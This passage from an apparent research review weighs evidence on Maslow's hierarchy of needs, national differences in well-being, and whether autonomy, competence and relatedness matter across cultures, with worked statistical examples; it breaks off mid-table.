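Suppose a village has 160 adults. Forty have both enough food and a close friend, 40 have only food, 40 have only a friend, and 40 have neither. The table shows what each group's average ladder answer might be in two cases. In the first, the benefits of food and friendship add up. In the second, friendship helps only people who have enough food.

| What people have | Needs add up | Food must come first |
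|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Friend only | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Food only | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Both | 5.6 | 6.2 |

In both patterns, having a friend adds an average of 0.6 of a step across the village. To tell the patterns apart, researchers score each need as 1 if it is met and 0 if it isn't, multiply the scores and add the product to their model. The product is 1 only for people who have both food and a friend. If including it improves the model's predictions, the benefit of meeting one need depends on whether the other is met, which statisticians call an interaction. If food must come first and ladder answers have a standard deviation of 2 steps, the product explains about 2% of the variance, as much as friendship does by itself.

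Tay and Diener tested the interactions between all 15 pairs of the six needs and found that together these interactions explained at most about 1% more of the variance between individuals. So the effect of meeting one need depends little on whether the others are met.

If the other five needs benefited only people whose basic needs were met, the interactions between basic needs and the other needs would probably have explained more than the 1% or less of variance they did. Suppose three-quarters of people have met their basic needs, and the other needs are equally common among people with and without enough food. Under such a strict order, the interactions should explain about a third as much variance as the other five needs themselves. Those needs explained about 22% of the variance in positive feelings and 5% in life evaluation, so the interactions should have added roughly 7% and nearly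 2%. The actual figure is hard to reconcile with a strict order for positive feelings. For life evaluation, the gap is small enough that friendship and respect might still help hungry people somewhat less than others.

One earlier result fits the idea that meeting other needs benefits people more once their basic needs are met. Calvo and colleagues found that having someone to count on was less strongly associated with well-being in poor countries than in richer ones. But the association was still present in most countries, and less reliable survey answers in some poor countries could have made it look weaker there.

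Averages can also hide a limit that an unmet need places on well-being. Friends may improve a hungry person's life, for example, but only up to a point. In *Are Basic Psychological Needs Necessary*, Ding and Kuvaas (2025) tested whether employees can do well with a psychological need unmet. Among 550 employees in Germany and 417 in Britain and the United States, they found the clearest limits on vigour and interest in work for its own sake.

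Such limits could appear even if the effects of different needs add together, because someone with little autonomy lacks one source of well-being and would find it harder to reach the highest levels. These employees' answers also cannot show whether hunger limits how high well-being can go, but they do show that the needs Maslow placed higher up may limit it.

### People who are poor or unsafe

Many people in the World Poll have met their basic needs, so studies of poor and insecure groups are a useful check. Psychologists asked 224 young adults in South Africa how safe they felt from danger, and 357 poor adults in China how financially secure they felt. In both groups, people who felt more secure reported higher well-being. So did people whose needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were better satisfied, and this link was as strong among those who felt insecure as among those who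 felt secure.

This is direct evidence against the idea that people benefit from meeting other needs only after their basic needs are met, but it covers few people with very low safety scores. About 19% of the South Africans and 38% of the Chinese scored below the midpoint for safety. Only about 12 South Africans and 29 Chinese were in the lowest category, too few to reveal a moderate difference between them and everyone else.

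*Enhancing Need Satisfaction to Reduce Psychological Distress in Syrian Refugees* reports an experiment with 41 Syrians in Jordan who had fled within the previous two years. Researchers randomly assigned them to either a week of activities meant to satisfy their psychological needs or a neutral comparison. The activities group had less need frustration and fewer symptoms of depression and stress than the comparison group, but not fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. With only about 20 people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Still, the activities did not provide housing or income, so their benefit did not depend on meeting those needs first.

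Losing a home can itself frustrate psychological needs. *The Relationship between Wellbeing, Self-Determination, and Resettlement Stress for Asylum-Seeking Mothers* describes how this happens to people seeking asylum. Waiting for a decision leaves them with little control over their lives. Employers may not recognize their degrees, which undermines their sense of competence. They also lose relatives and face discrimination. Providing housing and food would not solve most of these problems.

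The best-known evidence from very poor places comes from Calcutta, India, where Biswas-Diener and Diener (2001, *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*) interviewed 83 people who lived in slum housing, in brothels as sex workers, or on the streets. On average, they rated their lives as a whole slightly below neutral but were satisfied with the specific parts they were asked about. The slum residents rated their lives higher than the other two groups did, and almost as high as Indian students did.

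Biswas-Diener and Diener suggest that strong social relationships explain part of this. Their explanation is plausible and, if correct, would be evidence that meeting other needs can help people before their basic needs are met. But comparing the average scores of poor and richer groups cannot show that relationships made the difference, because low expectations could have had the same effect. The interviews also don't suggest that poverty is harmless, since more affluent groups were clearly more satisfied.

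In 2019, researchers working with a local charity returned to the city, now called Kolkata, and interviewed 164 people in six slums, nine out of ten women. Their average ladder answer, converted to the usual 0-to-10 scale, was 4.27. Gallup's average for Delhi was 4.01, and chance could easily explain the difference. Residents were most satisfied with their social relationships and least satisfied with their finances. Those with higher incomes, and those who were less deprived in health, education and living standards, placed themselves higher on the ladder.

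The comparison with Delhi is rough, because the two organizations used different ladders and different interviewers. Most of the slum residents could also meet their daily needs. Their main problems were poor housing, few possessions and the threat of eviction, so they differed a good deal from Maslow's starving man.

Cox used the Calcutta design in Nicaragua with sex workers, people living at a city dump, and poor people in towns and in the countryside. The most marginalized urban groups again reported slightly negative well-being. Cox also tested whether personality, income, social support and social rootedness predicted well-being. Only income and social support were significant predictors, each with the other in the model. This is more informative than the Calcutta averages because it shows that people with more support reported higher well-being than others who were about as poor, as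 expected if meeting each need adds separately to well-being.

Maasai herders in Kenya show a wider gap between material and emotional well-being. Biswas-Diener, Diener and the psychologist Joar Vittersø compared them with the Inughuit, a hunting people in Greenland, and with Amish people in the United States. Scientific American's *The Many Faces of Happiness* reports that the Maasai were less satisfied with their income and food than the other two groups but the happiest overall.

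| Group | Number of people | Own reports | Reports by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 127 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Inughuit | 179 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Amish | 52 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Some of the Maasai's lead could come from how the researchers collected the answers. Maasai interviewers from another region questioned them aloud, whereas the Amish filled in a form at home. People may give more cheerful answers to an interviewer than on paper. But the peer reports make it less likely that the Maasai were just pretending to be happier than they were.

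However, the Maasai had food. They were less satisfied with it than the Amish were with theirs, but all three groups averaged above neutral on every measure in the study, including satisfaction with particular areas of life. The Maasai's happiness, like the high life satisfaction in small-scale societies with little cash, shows that people can do well with few possessions, but not what friendship can do for someone who has nothing to eat.

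### Do people meet their needs in order?

Tay and Diener studied the order of fulfilment with an item-response model, a tool that exam boards use to compare questions. In an exam, a pupil's chance of a correct answer depends on the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the question. Here, a person's chance of having met a need depends on how common it is to meet that need, how well the person has met their needs in general, and how well people in their country have:

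logit P = intercept + a × (person's overall fulfilment) + b × (country's overall fulfilment)

P is the probability of having met the need. Its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, P divided by 1 − P. Both overall scores are 0 for an average person or country and negative below average. The intercept therefore gives the chance for an average person in an average country, and *a* and *b* show how quickly it changes with the two scores.

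| Need | Intercept | a (person) | b (country) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic needs | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Respect | 0.73 | 2.08 | −0.19 |

Take a person at −1 in an average country. For basic needs, the logit is 1.01 − 0.46 = 0.55. The odds are e to the power of 0.55, or about 1.73 to 1, and dividing 1.73 by 2.73 gives a probability of 63%. For respect, the logit is 0.73 − 2.08 = −1.35, which gives only 21%. The same calculation for other people gives these results:

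| Person | Country | Basic needs met | Respect met |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Average | 63% | 21% |
| Average | Average | 73% | 67% |
| +1 | Average | 81% | 94% |
| Average | −2 | 47% | 75% |

People don't always have to meet their basic needs first, because in some groups more people have met their need for respect than their basic needs. This is true of people at +1 in overall fulfilment. It is also true of average people in a country at −2, of whom three-quarters have met their need for respect and fewer than half have met their basic needs. People with low overall fulfilment in an average country do fit Maslow's order, since they are three times as likely to have met their basic needs as their need for respect.

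The model also implies that many people are respected but lack enough food or shelter. Item-response models usually assume that, among people with the same overall scores, meeting one need is unrelated to meeting another. On that assumption, 18% of average people in an average country have met their need for respect but not their basic needs. In a country at −2, the figure is 40%.

The contrast between the two needs among people at −1 comes partly from the method. Respect has a steep slope because people who report it also tend to report that other needs, such as friendship and mastery, are met. Someone who lacks respect therefore tends to get a low overall score. The order also depends on how demanding the questions are. Tay and Diener counted the need for respect as met only if people had felt proud the previous day and been treated with respect all day. With an easier test, more people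 would have met it, and respect would have seemed to come earlier. Their results are therefore better evidence against a strict order than for any particular order.

The order of the psychosocial needs was fairly similar across countries. Whether people had met their basic and safety needs depended more on where they lived.

Following countries over time suits the claim better. In *Testing Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs*, Hagerty (1999) compiled yearly figures for 88 countries from 1960 to 1994, with measures for all five of Maslow's groups of needs. The sequence in which countries made progress agreed significantly with Maslow's. Progress also followed parts of an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then faster, then slow again. But countries could improve in several areas at once, and Hagerty rejected the idea that they have to slow down in one to speed up in another.

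This is the best evidence for an order of fulfilment, but it is about countries, not the people in them. A government may be able to improve the food supply faster than it can improve people's chances of using their talents, whatever its citizens want most. And a country where food improves before self-esteem can still have millions of confident people with poor diets.

In *The hierarchy of needs empirical examination of Maslow's theory*, Rojas, Méndez and Watkins-Fassler (2023) used a large representative survey from Mexico. They rejected both the assumption that people satisfy their needs in sequence and the idea that following Maslow's sequence would be best for well-being. They recommended that governments pursue several needs together.

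In *Change in Maslow's hierarchy of basic needs*, Méndez and Rojas (2024) analyzed interviews with 38,560 Mexican adults from 2014. They scored each need from 0 to 10 and sorted people into low, medium and high groups.

| Need | Low | High | Life satisfaction, low group | Life satisfaction, high group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological | 22.5% | 18.1% | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 44.2% | 5.8 | 8.5 |
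| Love and belonging | 1.5% | 76.8% | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Esteem | 1.2% | 80.0% | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| Self-actualization | 0.7% | 77.9% | 4.4 | 8.3 |

The percentages almost reverse Maslow's order and limit how many people could have followed it. Even if everyone with a low score for belonging also had a low score for physiological needs, at least 93% of the people with low physiological scores would have a medium or high score for belonging.

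But the scores are not comparable. For physiological needs, Méndez and Rojas combined answers about running short of food with how often people ate meat, fruit and fish, and whether they owned eight household goods, including a car, a computer and a microwave. Many people outside the high group may have had plenty to eat but no car. For belonging, people rated their satisfaction with their social, emotional and family lives, which most people rate highly. The reversed order could therefore come largely from measuring possessions for one need and satisfaction for the other.

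The same problem affects the finding that belonging was the best predictor of life satisfaction. Belonging alone explained 28.7% of the variance, compared with about 7% for physiological needs. In Tay and Diener's worldwide data, by contrast, basic needs were the best predictor of life evaluation. The Mexican survey measured both belonging and life satisfaction with satisfaction ratings from 0 to 10, so people who tend to give high ratings would strengthen the link between them. Even without this effect, a need can be the best predictor across a whole population while meeting it does little for people who are hungry. Méndez and Rojas did not report whether belonging mattered less to hungry people.

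Lacking basic security can still make other needs harder to meet. *Need Depriving Effects of Financial Insecurity* reports four studies, in two of which the researchers had people reflect on their own situation or imagine a hypothetical one. Financial insecurity left people's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness less satisfied and lowered their well-being, at different income levels. This suggests a looser order of needs, in which a shortage of money makes friendship and self-respect harder to attain but doesn't rule them out. Real hardship could have a stronger effect than imagined hardship.

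### What do people want first?

To test the order in which people pursue their needs, researchers have to ask people what they want or watch what they do. The studies of insecurity in South Africa and China included questions about what people wanted. In both countries, people who felt safe wanted autonomy, competence and relatedness less than people who felt threatened did, which is the opposite of what Maslow's theory predicts.

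In China, the pattern was clearest among people with little financial security. The less secure they were, the more they wanted to satisfy their psychological needs. They may have wanted this more because those needs were less satisfied, which is how Maslow thought people respond to an unmet need. If so, he was wrong to expect that worries about money would push other desires aside.

Young refugees also describe a lack of friends alongside a lack of more basic things. In *'A labyrinth with no way out'*, a study of Arabic-speaking refugees, participants described trouble making friends and too little time for family. One 22-year-old student from Syria said that ordinary conversations with other students made her anxious. But a refugee at university in a new country has usually left the worst danger behind, so Maslow would also predict a need for friends at that point.

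Rankings of needs are weaker evidence, since people who have never gone hungry may underrate food. Montag and colleagues collected rankings from 850 people, mostly women, who had joined a German-language online study that offered feedback on their smartphone use, so probably few of them were short of food.

None of these studies included people in a famine, so Maslow's description of a starving man who can think of nothing but food could be accurate even if ordinary money worries don't have that effect.

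### What remains of Maslow's hierarchy

In *Life satisfaction and Maslow's hierarchy of needs*, Pawsey, Cramer and DeBlock (2023) tested Maslow's theory with World Values Survey data from 69,000 people in 48 countries. Satisfaction with money and health predicted individuals' life satisfaction, as did work, leisure and the importance people placed on family and friends. Pawsey and colleagues counted this in Maslow's favour. It gives his list of needs some support, although people can value friends without having them. But it doesn't show that needs must be met in his order, because the same result would appear if people met them in a different order or in no set order.

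It is also doubtful that there are five separate levels to put in order. Méndez and Rojas found only four clusters among their 14 measures, because esteem and self-actualization merged into one. Montag and colleagues found that answers to a 50-item questionnaire fitted Maslow's five groups poorly, scoring 0.69 on an index for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. Better measures might separate esteem from self-actualization, but with the present questions there is little point in asking which comes first.

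The idea that psychological needs benefit people only after their basic needs are met has the least support. Meeting psychological needs predicts well-being even among people who are poor or unsafe, and tests of whether this link depends on basic needs make a strict rule unlikely in the worldwide data. Countries tend to meet basic needs first as they develop, but so many individuals are exceptions that this pattern is a poor guide to what a particular person lacks. People may pursue basic needs first when they are extremely hungry, but nobody has tested this well.

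Governments and charities can still have good reasons to provide food first. Hunger can kill within weeks, which loneliness rarely does, and food is easier to deliver than friendship. Both reasons hold even if hungry people benefit from company, so an aid agency that accepts them would still have reason to keep families together in a refugee camp and let people choose and cook their own meals from the first day.

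## How much does the country someone lives in matter?

The country people live in predicts how they rate their lives much better than it predicts how they felt yesterday. In Tay and Diener's data, differences between countries accounted for 24% of the variation in life evaluation, but only 6% in positive feelings and 4% in negative feelings. People also rated their lives higher where more people in their country had enough food and shelter, even after Tay and Diener adjusted for how well each person's own needs were met. Migrants' ratings move most of the way towards those of their new country, so inherited temperament is unlikely to be the main reason countries differ. It is much less clear which features of a country matter, because rich countries also tend to be more democratic and more individualist.

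### Between countries and within them

The World Happiness Report (2018) gives a worldwide standard deviation of 2.3 steps for ladder answers in World Poll interviews from 2015 to 2017. If countries account for 24% of the variance, national averages typically lie about 1.1 steps from the world average, and people about 2 steps from their own country's average, so two people in the same country often differ more than two national averages do.

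The contrast between life evaluation and feelings also appears with other survey questions. *The Impact of Democracy on People's Well-Being through Enhanced Autonomy* (Waterschoot and Ryan, 2026) used a survey of 33 European countries. Differences between countries accounted for 15% of the variation in life satisfaction, but only 3% in how lively and cheerful people had felt and 7% in tension, low mood and loneliness. One plausible reason is that daily feelings depend heavily on friends, colleagues and events, which vary within every country, whereas people judging their whole lives also consider their prospects and living conditions.

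### When other people's needs matter

Suppose Ana and Binta both have enough food and shelter, and have met their other needs equally well. In Ana's country 90% of people have met their basic needs, compared with 50% in Binta's. Tay and Diener's result implies that Ana will probably rate her life higher. In the invented figures below, having enough food and shelter adds 0.8 of a step to a person's rating, and each additional 10% of compatriots who have them adds 0.3.

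| Person's own basic needs | 50% of compatriots have enough | 90% of compatriots have enough |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Met | 4.8 (Binta) | 6.0 (Ana) |

If these links were causal, a programme that fed and housed another 10% of people in Binta's country would raise the national average by 0.38 of a step. Of that, 0.08 would come from meeting the recipients' own needs, and 0.30 would come from everyone living in a country where more people have food and shelter. Researchers who looked only at individuals' own needs would miss most of the benefit.

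But the second effect could be partly an illusion. Binta may truthfully say that she had enough money for food, even if she ate a poorer diet than Ana and worried about next month. Yes-or-no answers don't show these differences. The national percentage then helps predict Binta's ladder answer because it contains information about her own situation, not because her neighbours' hunger affects her.

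### Livability theory

In *Livability Theory*, the Dutch sociologist Ruut Veenhoven (2014) argues that countries should matter because some societies meet human needs better than others. He defines livability as the fit between a society's arrangements and human needs and capacities. In his theory, meeting innate needs feels good, and these feelings determine how much people like their lives. Whether people can meet their needs depends on their living conditions and on how well they can use those conditions. Improving the fit should therefore make people happier.

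There are two main kinds of rival theory. In comparison theories, people are happy when what they have comes close to what they want, and their wants grow as they get more. In trait theories, happiness is a stable characteristic that people inherit or acquire early in life. Veenhoven argues that both imply similar average happiness everywhere, but the averages he cites range from 2.8 in Togo to 8.2 in Denmark.

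A large gap in well-being between Togo and Denmark doesn't rule out the theory that people judge their lives by comparison, because people in Togo might compare their lives with life in Denmark. Nor does it rule out the theory that well-being depends on traits, because a whole nation could share a trait. *Subjective Well-Being in Nations* describes a theory that France's many revolutions left its people with a cynical view of life.

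Changes over time are stronger evidence against fixed national traits. Veenhoven points to the sharp fall in Russian happiness after the rouble crisis of the late 1990s. The World Happiness Report found that Venezuela's average ladder answer fell by 2.2 steps between 2008–2010 and 2015–2017, while Togo's rose by 1.2. National character could hardly change that much in under a decade.

However, researchers are better at predicting which countries have high averages than at predicting how those averages will change. The World Happiness Report's six factors, such as GDP and social support, explain most of the differences between national averages. But across ten world regions, the changes predicted from these factors had a correlation of only 0.3 with the actual changes. South Asia's average fell by more than half a step, although the factors predicted a substantial rise. Living conditions may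 still explain the changes, but the six factors don't capture those conditions well.

Livability theory also does not easily explain why, in Tay and Diener's data, countries differ much less in feelings than in life evaluation. If meeting needs makes people like their lives by making them feel good, countries should differ about as much in both. Veenhoven may be right that conditions matter but wrong about how they influence people's judgements.

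### How a country might affect its people

A country may affect its residents' well-being through its public services. Someone with enough to eat still benefits from good hospitals and schools, which the World Poll's questions about needs don't cover. Residents may also feel more secure. A person who has food today may worry less about losing it in a country where few people go hungry, just as employed people rated their lives higher where unemployment among similar people was low.

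Trust may matter too. Calvo and colleagues analyzed data on trust from 56,561 people in 66 countries. In most of these countries, those who thought people can be trusted rated their lives higher and reported better feelings. The researchers suggest that richer countries may simply have more trust and social ties. But happy people may also find it easier to trust others, so the link doesn't prove that living among trustworthy people raises well-being.

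Finally, people may care about their compatriots. Seeing children beg could make someone think less of life in their country, even if their own children are well fed. But if distress at other people's hardship were the main reason that country matters, we would expect negative feelings to differ a good deal between countries, and only 4% of the variation in those feelings is between countries.

Veenhoven (2009) suggests that a better society makes its citizens happier and that happy citizens, in turn, help to make a better society. A contented population might find it easier to cooperate, run honest institutions and supply everyone with food.

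### What happens when people move

Migration is a better test because people keep their upbringing but change their surroundings. If temperament or early culture fixes how people judge their lives, migrants should still resemble the people they left behind, but they should come to resemble their new neighbours if current conditions matter more.

The World Happiness Report used interviews from 2005 to 2017 to compare people born abroad with people born locally in 117 countries. The two groups' average ladder answers had a correlation of 0.96. A further analysis of 107 countries separated the influence of the host country from that of the country of origin, allowing for how welcoming each host country was to migrants. Migrants' average answer was 0.73 of a step higher where the locals' average was one step higher, and 0.24 of a step higher where the average in their countries of origin was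 one step higher.

The World Poll has too few migrants in each country to compare many nationalities in one place, but large surveys in Canada and the United Kingdom make this possible. They measure life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Where people came from | Average in those countries | Migrants in the UK | Migrants in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 countries with enough migrants in both | 6.08 | 7.57 | 7.81 |
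| The Latin American countries among them | About 7.0 | 7.71 | 8.01 |

Migrants from the same 63 countries had different average life satisfaction in Canada and the UK, in each case close to the local average. In Canada, differences between groups of migrants were less than a quarter as large as differences between their countries of origin. Country of origin still had some influence. If two countries were 2 points apart, their migrants would differ by about 0.2 points in Canada and 0.25 in the UK. Latin Americans remained slightly more satisfied than other migrants in both places.

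These results are strong evidence against the idea that national differences are mostly fixed in people by birth or childhood. They don't show that other people's needs matter separately from one's own, because migrants' own circumstances usually change too. Migrants may earn more, get better medical care and have more freedom. Their answers about social support and freedom also closely followed those of locals, so some of the convergence could come from changes in how well their own needs were met.

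Migrants are not a random sample either. The people who manage to move may be healthier or more determined than those who stay, although adjusting for selection did not change the Canadian result. The World Poll also misses many migrants, partly because interviewers offered few languages and did not visit refugee camps. People born abroad made up 5.7% of its respondents, compared with an average of 8.6% in United Nations figures. Migrants may also learn to use a satisfaction scale as their new neighbours do, which would bring their answers closer to their neighbours' even if their lives remained different.

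The benefits of moving depend on where people start and where they go. The Migration Policy Institute's *Does Migration Increase Happiness?* reports that international migrants rate their lives 9% higher on average after moving, and have about 5% more positive emotion and 7% less negative emotion. Hendriks, who wrote the article and led the study behind these figures, found a gain of 29% for people moving from sub-Saharan Africa to Europe, but little or none for Latin Americans moving to Europe or North America.

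The gains level off with time. Hendriks told Gallup that migrants become more critical of conditions in their new country, for example because they start comparing their incomes with those of better-off locals. Comparison theories may therefore help explain why the gains level off, but they don't explain why the initial gains are so large.

### National wealth or individualism?

In *What Is More Important for National Well-Being* (2011), Fischer and Boer compared how national wealth and individualism relate to well-being. Individualism is the degree to which a society encourages people to make their own choices instead of putting their group first. The researchers pooled studies of 420,599 people in 63 societies. These studies used established questionnaires to measure general distress, anxiety and emotional exhaustion from work.

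Their results for people's general tendency to feel anxious, scored from 0 to 1, follow the usual pattern. The table shows how much the score differs when a country is about one standard deviation higher on a given predictor.

| Predictor | Entered alone | Entered with the other |
|---|---|---|
| National wealth | −0.019 | +0.007 (not significant) |
| Individualism | −0.027 | −0.033 |

People in richer countries were less anxious, but wealth no longer predicted anxiety once the model included individualism. The same was true of current anxiety and exhaustion. Fischer and Boer conclude that wealth may improve well-being only by giving people more autonomy.

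The results for general distress were more complicated. Wealth had no clear linear link with distress. Greater individualism was associated with more distress among the more collectivist societies and less among the more individualist ones, though the decrease levelled off among the most individualist.

Wealth might also have dropped out because individualism stands in for good institutions, equality or something else that rich countries tend to have, which is not the explanation Fischer and Boer prefer. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart created one of the three scales in their individualism score. That scale usually includes a question about happiness, so the score overlaps somewhat with well-being. Individualism in this sense also differs from autonomy in self-determination theory, where a person who willingly puts family first can still be autonomous.

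Fischer and Boer studied only distress, and national wealth predicts life evaluation better than it predicts negative feelings. Their study is therefore weak evidence about whether money helps people judge their lives as good.

Some of the national samples were also very small. The Indian figure for current anxiety came from four people, and the Russian one from 28. Fischer and Boer gave small samples less weight, but even the larger ones often consisted of students, nurses or teachers instead of a cross-section of the country.

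### Democracy, perceived and measured

Waterschoot and Ryan expected people who see their country as democratic to feel more autonomy in their own lives and so to have higher well-being. Their first study used a survey of 54,673 people in 28 European countries, who rated how democratic their country was from 0 to 10. The study measured autonomy with two questions, which asked whether people made time for things they really wanted to do and whether they felt free to decide how to live.

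In each country, Waterschoot and Ryan calculated how much higher or lower people scored if they were one standard deviation higher on perceived democracy than others of the same age, gender and income. The table shows the averages, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Perceived democracy | Perceived democracy, with autonomy in the model | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.86 |
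| Life satisfaction | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Sense of meaning | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.66 |
| Ill-being | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.74 |

People who saw their country as more democratic also reported more autonomy (0.29 standard deviations), and this accounted for nearly all of the link between perceived democracy and well-being. But the figures for autonomy are so high that the autonomy questions may partly measure happiness. Contented people may readily say that they are free and that their country is democratic. The study cannot show that democracy increased autonomy or well-being.

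The other two studies added the Democracy Index, a score from the Economist Intelligence Unit that covers elections, civil liberties, participation and how well government works. People's perceptions matched the index only loosely.

| Comparison | Correlation between perceived democracy and the index |
|---|---|
| Between 33 European countries | 0.53 |
| Between 92 countries worldwide | 0.40 |
| Within countries over time | 0.14 |

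Waterschoot and Ryan suggest that people may judge a government by whether it provides order and growth, as well as by whether its elections are fair. Media and political messages could also shape their views, and some people may be afraid to answer candidly.

Waterschoot and Ryan conclude that people's experience of democracy matters more than democratic institutions. Their data only partly support this. Across the 92 countries, average autonomy correlated more strongly with perceived democracy (0.52) than with the democracy index (0.33). Across the 33 European countries, it correlated more strongly with the index (0.71) than with perceptions (0.53). In their model of the European data, accounting for perceptions reduced the index's link with autonomy from 0.72 to 0.23. But the simple correlations imply that it should fall only to about 0.60, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the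 model.

The evidence on change over time is weaker still. It covers only 57 of the 92 countries, most of which had just two rounds of interviews. When perceived democracy rose, the accompanying change in autonomy accounted for a rise in life satisfaction of just 0.04 standard deviations. Even this may not describe national change. There are only about 138 national averages, too few for a correlation of 0.14 to be as statistically significant as Waterschoot and Ryan report. They probably analysed individual answers, so differences between people may have influenced the result.

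### Why national averages can mislead

A correlation between countries can describe individuals badly. In the European data, perceived democracy and life satisfaction correlated at 0.83 between countries but only 0.32 between people in the same country, although the questions were identical. Fischer and Boer scored whole societies on individualism, so their study cannot show that individualist people are less anxious than their more group-minded neighbours.

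Correlations across a small number of countries can be unreliable even when the data come from thousands of respondents. Fischer and Boer had data on general anxiety for 24 countries, and with that few, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction. With 92 countries it can still produce one of 0.2. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history and culture, so Denmark, Norway and Sweden provide less information than three unrelated countries would.

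The hardest problem is that national traits are correlated. Wealth and individualism share up to about half of their variance, which makes the estimate for each about 40% less precise than if they were unrelated. Researchers can separate their effects only by using countries that are high on one and low on the other, such as several in East Asia that are rich but fairly collectivist. Average exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 46 in Japan and Hong Kong and 49 in South Korea, compared with 26 in the Netherlands and 31 in Norway. If long working hours or a reluctance to sound cheerful caused the high East Asian scores, researchers would wrongly attribute them to a lack of individualism.

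## Do autonomy, competence and relatedness matter in every culture?

In almost every country where researchers have looked, people who feel autonomous, competent and close to others report higher well-being. Researchers mainly disagree about autonomy. A study of 66 countries found that its link with well-being was strongest in rich, individualist countries, but a review of research on young people found a stronger link in collectivist countries. Both results could be right, because they come from different age groups, different questions and probably different kinds of collectivist country.

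### Four positions on culture

Self-determination theorists hold that people everywhere need to act willingly, feel effective and feel close to others, but meet these needs in different ways. One woman might feel autonomous because she chose her own career, and another because she gladly took over her parents' shop.

Cultural psychologists such as Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama think the need for autonomy reflects a Western idea of the person. In their view, Western societies tend to see people as separate individuals who should express their own preferences, whereas many East Asian societies see people mainly in terms of their relationships and duties. Someone raised with the second view might judge a week by whether they met their duties to their family, and gain little from having done what they wanted.

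Vite, Patall and Chen (2024), in *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)‑Being for K‑12 Youth*, distinguish four positions between these extremes.

| Position | Where autonomy should have the strongest link with well-being |
|---|---|
| Strict universalism | Nowhere in particular, because the link is equally strong in all cultures |
| Compensation | Where people seldom get to feel autonomous |
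| Cultural matching | Where the culture prizes autonomy, though the link exists elsewhere too |
| Strict relativism | Only where the culture prizes autonomy |

Compensation means that satisfying a need helps people more when it has gone unmet. A rare chance to act freely might do more for a pupil in a very strict school than for one who often has such chances, just as a glass of water does more for someone who has had nothing to drink all day.

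Only strict relativists deny that autonomy benefits people everywhere. If the link between autonomy and well-being was positive in every country but stronger in some than in others, both strict universalists and strict relativists would be wrong.

### When someone else chooses

In 1999, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiments on the cultural psychologists' side. They gave word puzzles to American primary school children of European and Asian descent. Some children chose which puzzles to solve, while others were told that their mothers had chosen. The white children did best when they chose for themselves, and the Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen. In a second experiment, which used a computer game for practising maths, Asian American children did best when they thought their classmates had made the choices.

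Self-determination theorists reply that autonomy means acting willingly, which is different from being independent. *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy* gives the example of a hard-working executive who looks independent but feels controlled, because his self-worth depends entirely on success at work. Conversely, a girl who trusts her mother may willingly solve a puzzle her mother picked. Iyengar and Lepper varied who made the choice, which is different from how willing the children felt.

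This is a good reply, but it could make the theory impossible to refute. If children do well after someone else chooses for them, a defender can always say they must have endorsed the choice. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask children how willing they feel before finding out how well they do. If Asian American children felt pressured by their mothers' choice and still did best, that would be evidence against the theory.

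The reply also limits what self-determination theorists can claim. If autonomy means acting willingly, its universal importance is no reason for a school to offer more options to pupils who are happy to let their teachers decide. The experiments measured motivation and performance in children all living in the United States, so they provide little evidence about well-being in other countries.

Vite and colleagues report that a 1999 study by Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues compared 39 countries and found a stronger link between people's experience of freedom and their life satisfaction in the more individualist ones. This fits cultural matching, plausibly because people judge their lives by the standards of those around them. But the link was also positive in collectivist countries, which counts against strict relativism. The study also measured freedom rather than willingness, so the reply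 to the choice experiments applies here too.

In a 2020 study by Zhong and colleagues, Chinese children whose needs for competence and relatedness were better satisfied had fewer symptoms of depression, but satisfaction of their need for autonomy was not significantly related to their symptoms. The researchers suggested that academic success and good relationships are more central to Chinese culture. Strict relativists can cite this result, but it could easily be an exception, since Vite and colleagues found only a few studies of young people in which autonomy had no link with well-being.

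Tay and Diener found that autonomy and social support both barely predicted life evaluation in Southeast Asia. If people benefit most from whatever their culture prizes, as relativists argue, a low regard for autonomy could explain the first result, but social support should have been an especially good predictor in a region where family ties are so important. Something other than a low regard for autonomy must explain at least part of the Southeast Asian pattern.

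### Does autonomy help people who don't want it?

Self-determination theorists expect autonomy to help even people who have no particular wish for it. Beiwen Chen and colleagues tested this in 2015. They asked 685 students in Belgium and China, with an average age of 17, how much they valued each need. They then asked 1,051 slightly older people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States how much they wanted each need satisfied. In the four-country sample, satisfaction of each need predicted well-being even after accounting for the other two, and these links did not differ significantly between countries. The links also did not depend on how much people valued or wanted the need, so students who cared little about autonomy seemed to benefit from it as much as those who cared a great deal.

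This counts against the idea that autonomy matters only to people who have learned to value it. But culture could still matter in other ways, such as through how others respond to a person's choices. A woman who chooses her own husband may gain less from the choice if her family stops speaking to her, however much she values autonomy.

What people say they want may also be a poor guide to what they need because someone with plenty of autonomy may express little desire for it, as someone who has just eaten may not want food. In research by Kennon Sheldon and Alexander Gunz, people whose need for autonomy was frustrated tended to want more of it.

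The four-country study was too small to show that the needs matter equally everywhere. If the four groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 260 people, and a difference of 0.15 between two countries' correlations could easily go undetected in samples that small. Most participants were also students, and students in Peru and Belgium may be more alike than farmers in those countries.

### Does the questionnaire work everywhere?

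Chen and colleagues also introduced the Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, which has become the most widely used questionnaire on the three needs. It gives each person six scores, one for the satisfaction and one for the frustration of each need. Before comparing these scores across countries, researchers have to check for measurement invariance, usually at three increasingly strict levels.

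| Level | What must be the same in each country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which need | Only whether people's answers separate the needs in the same way |
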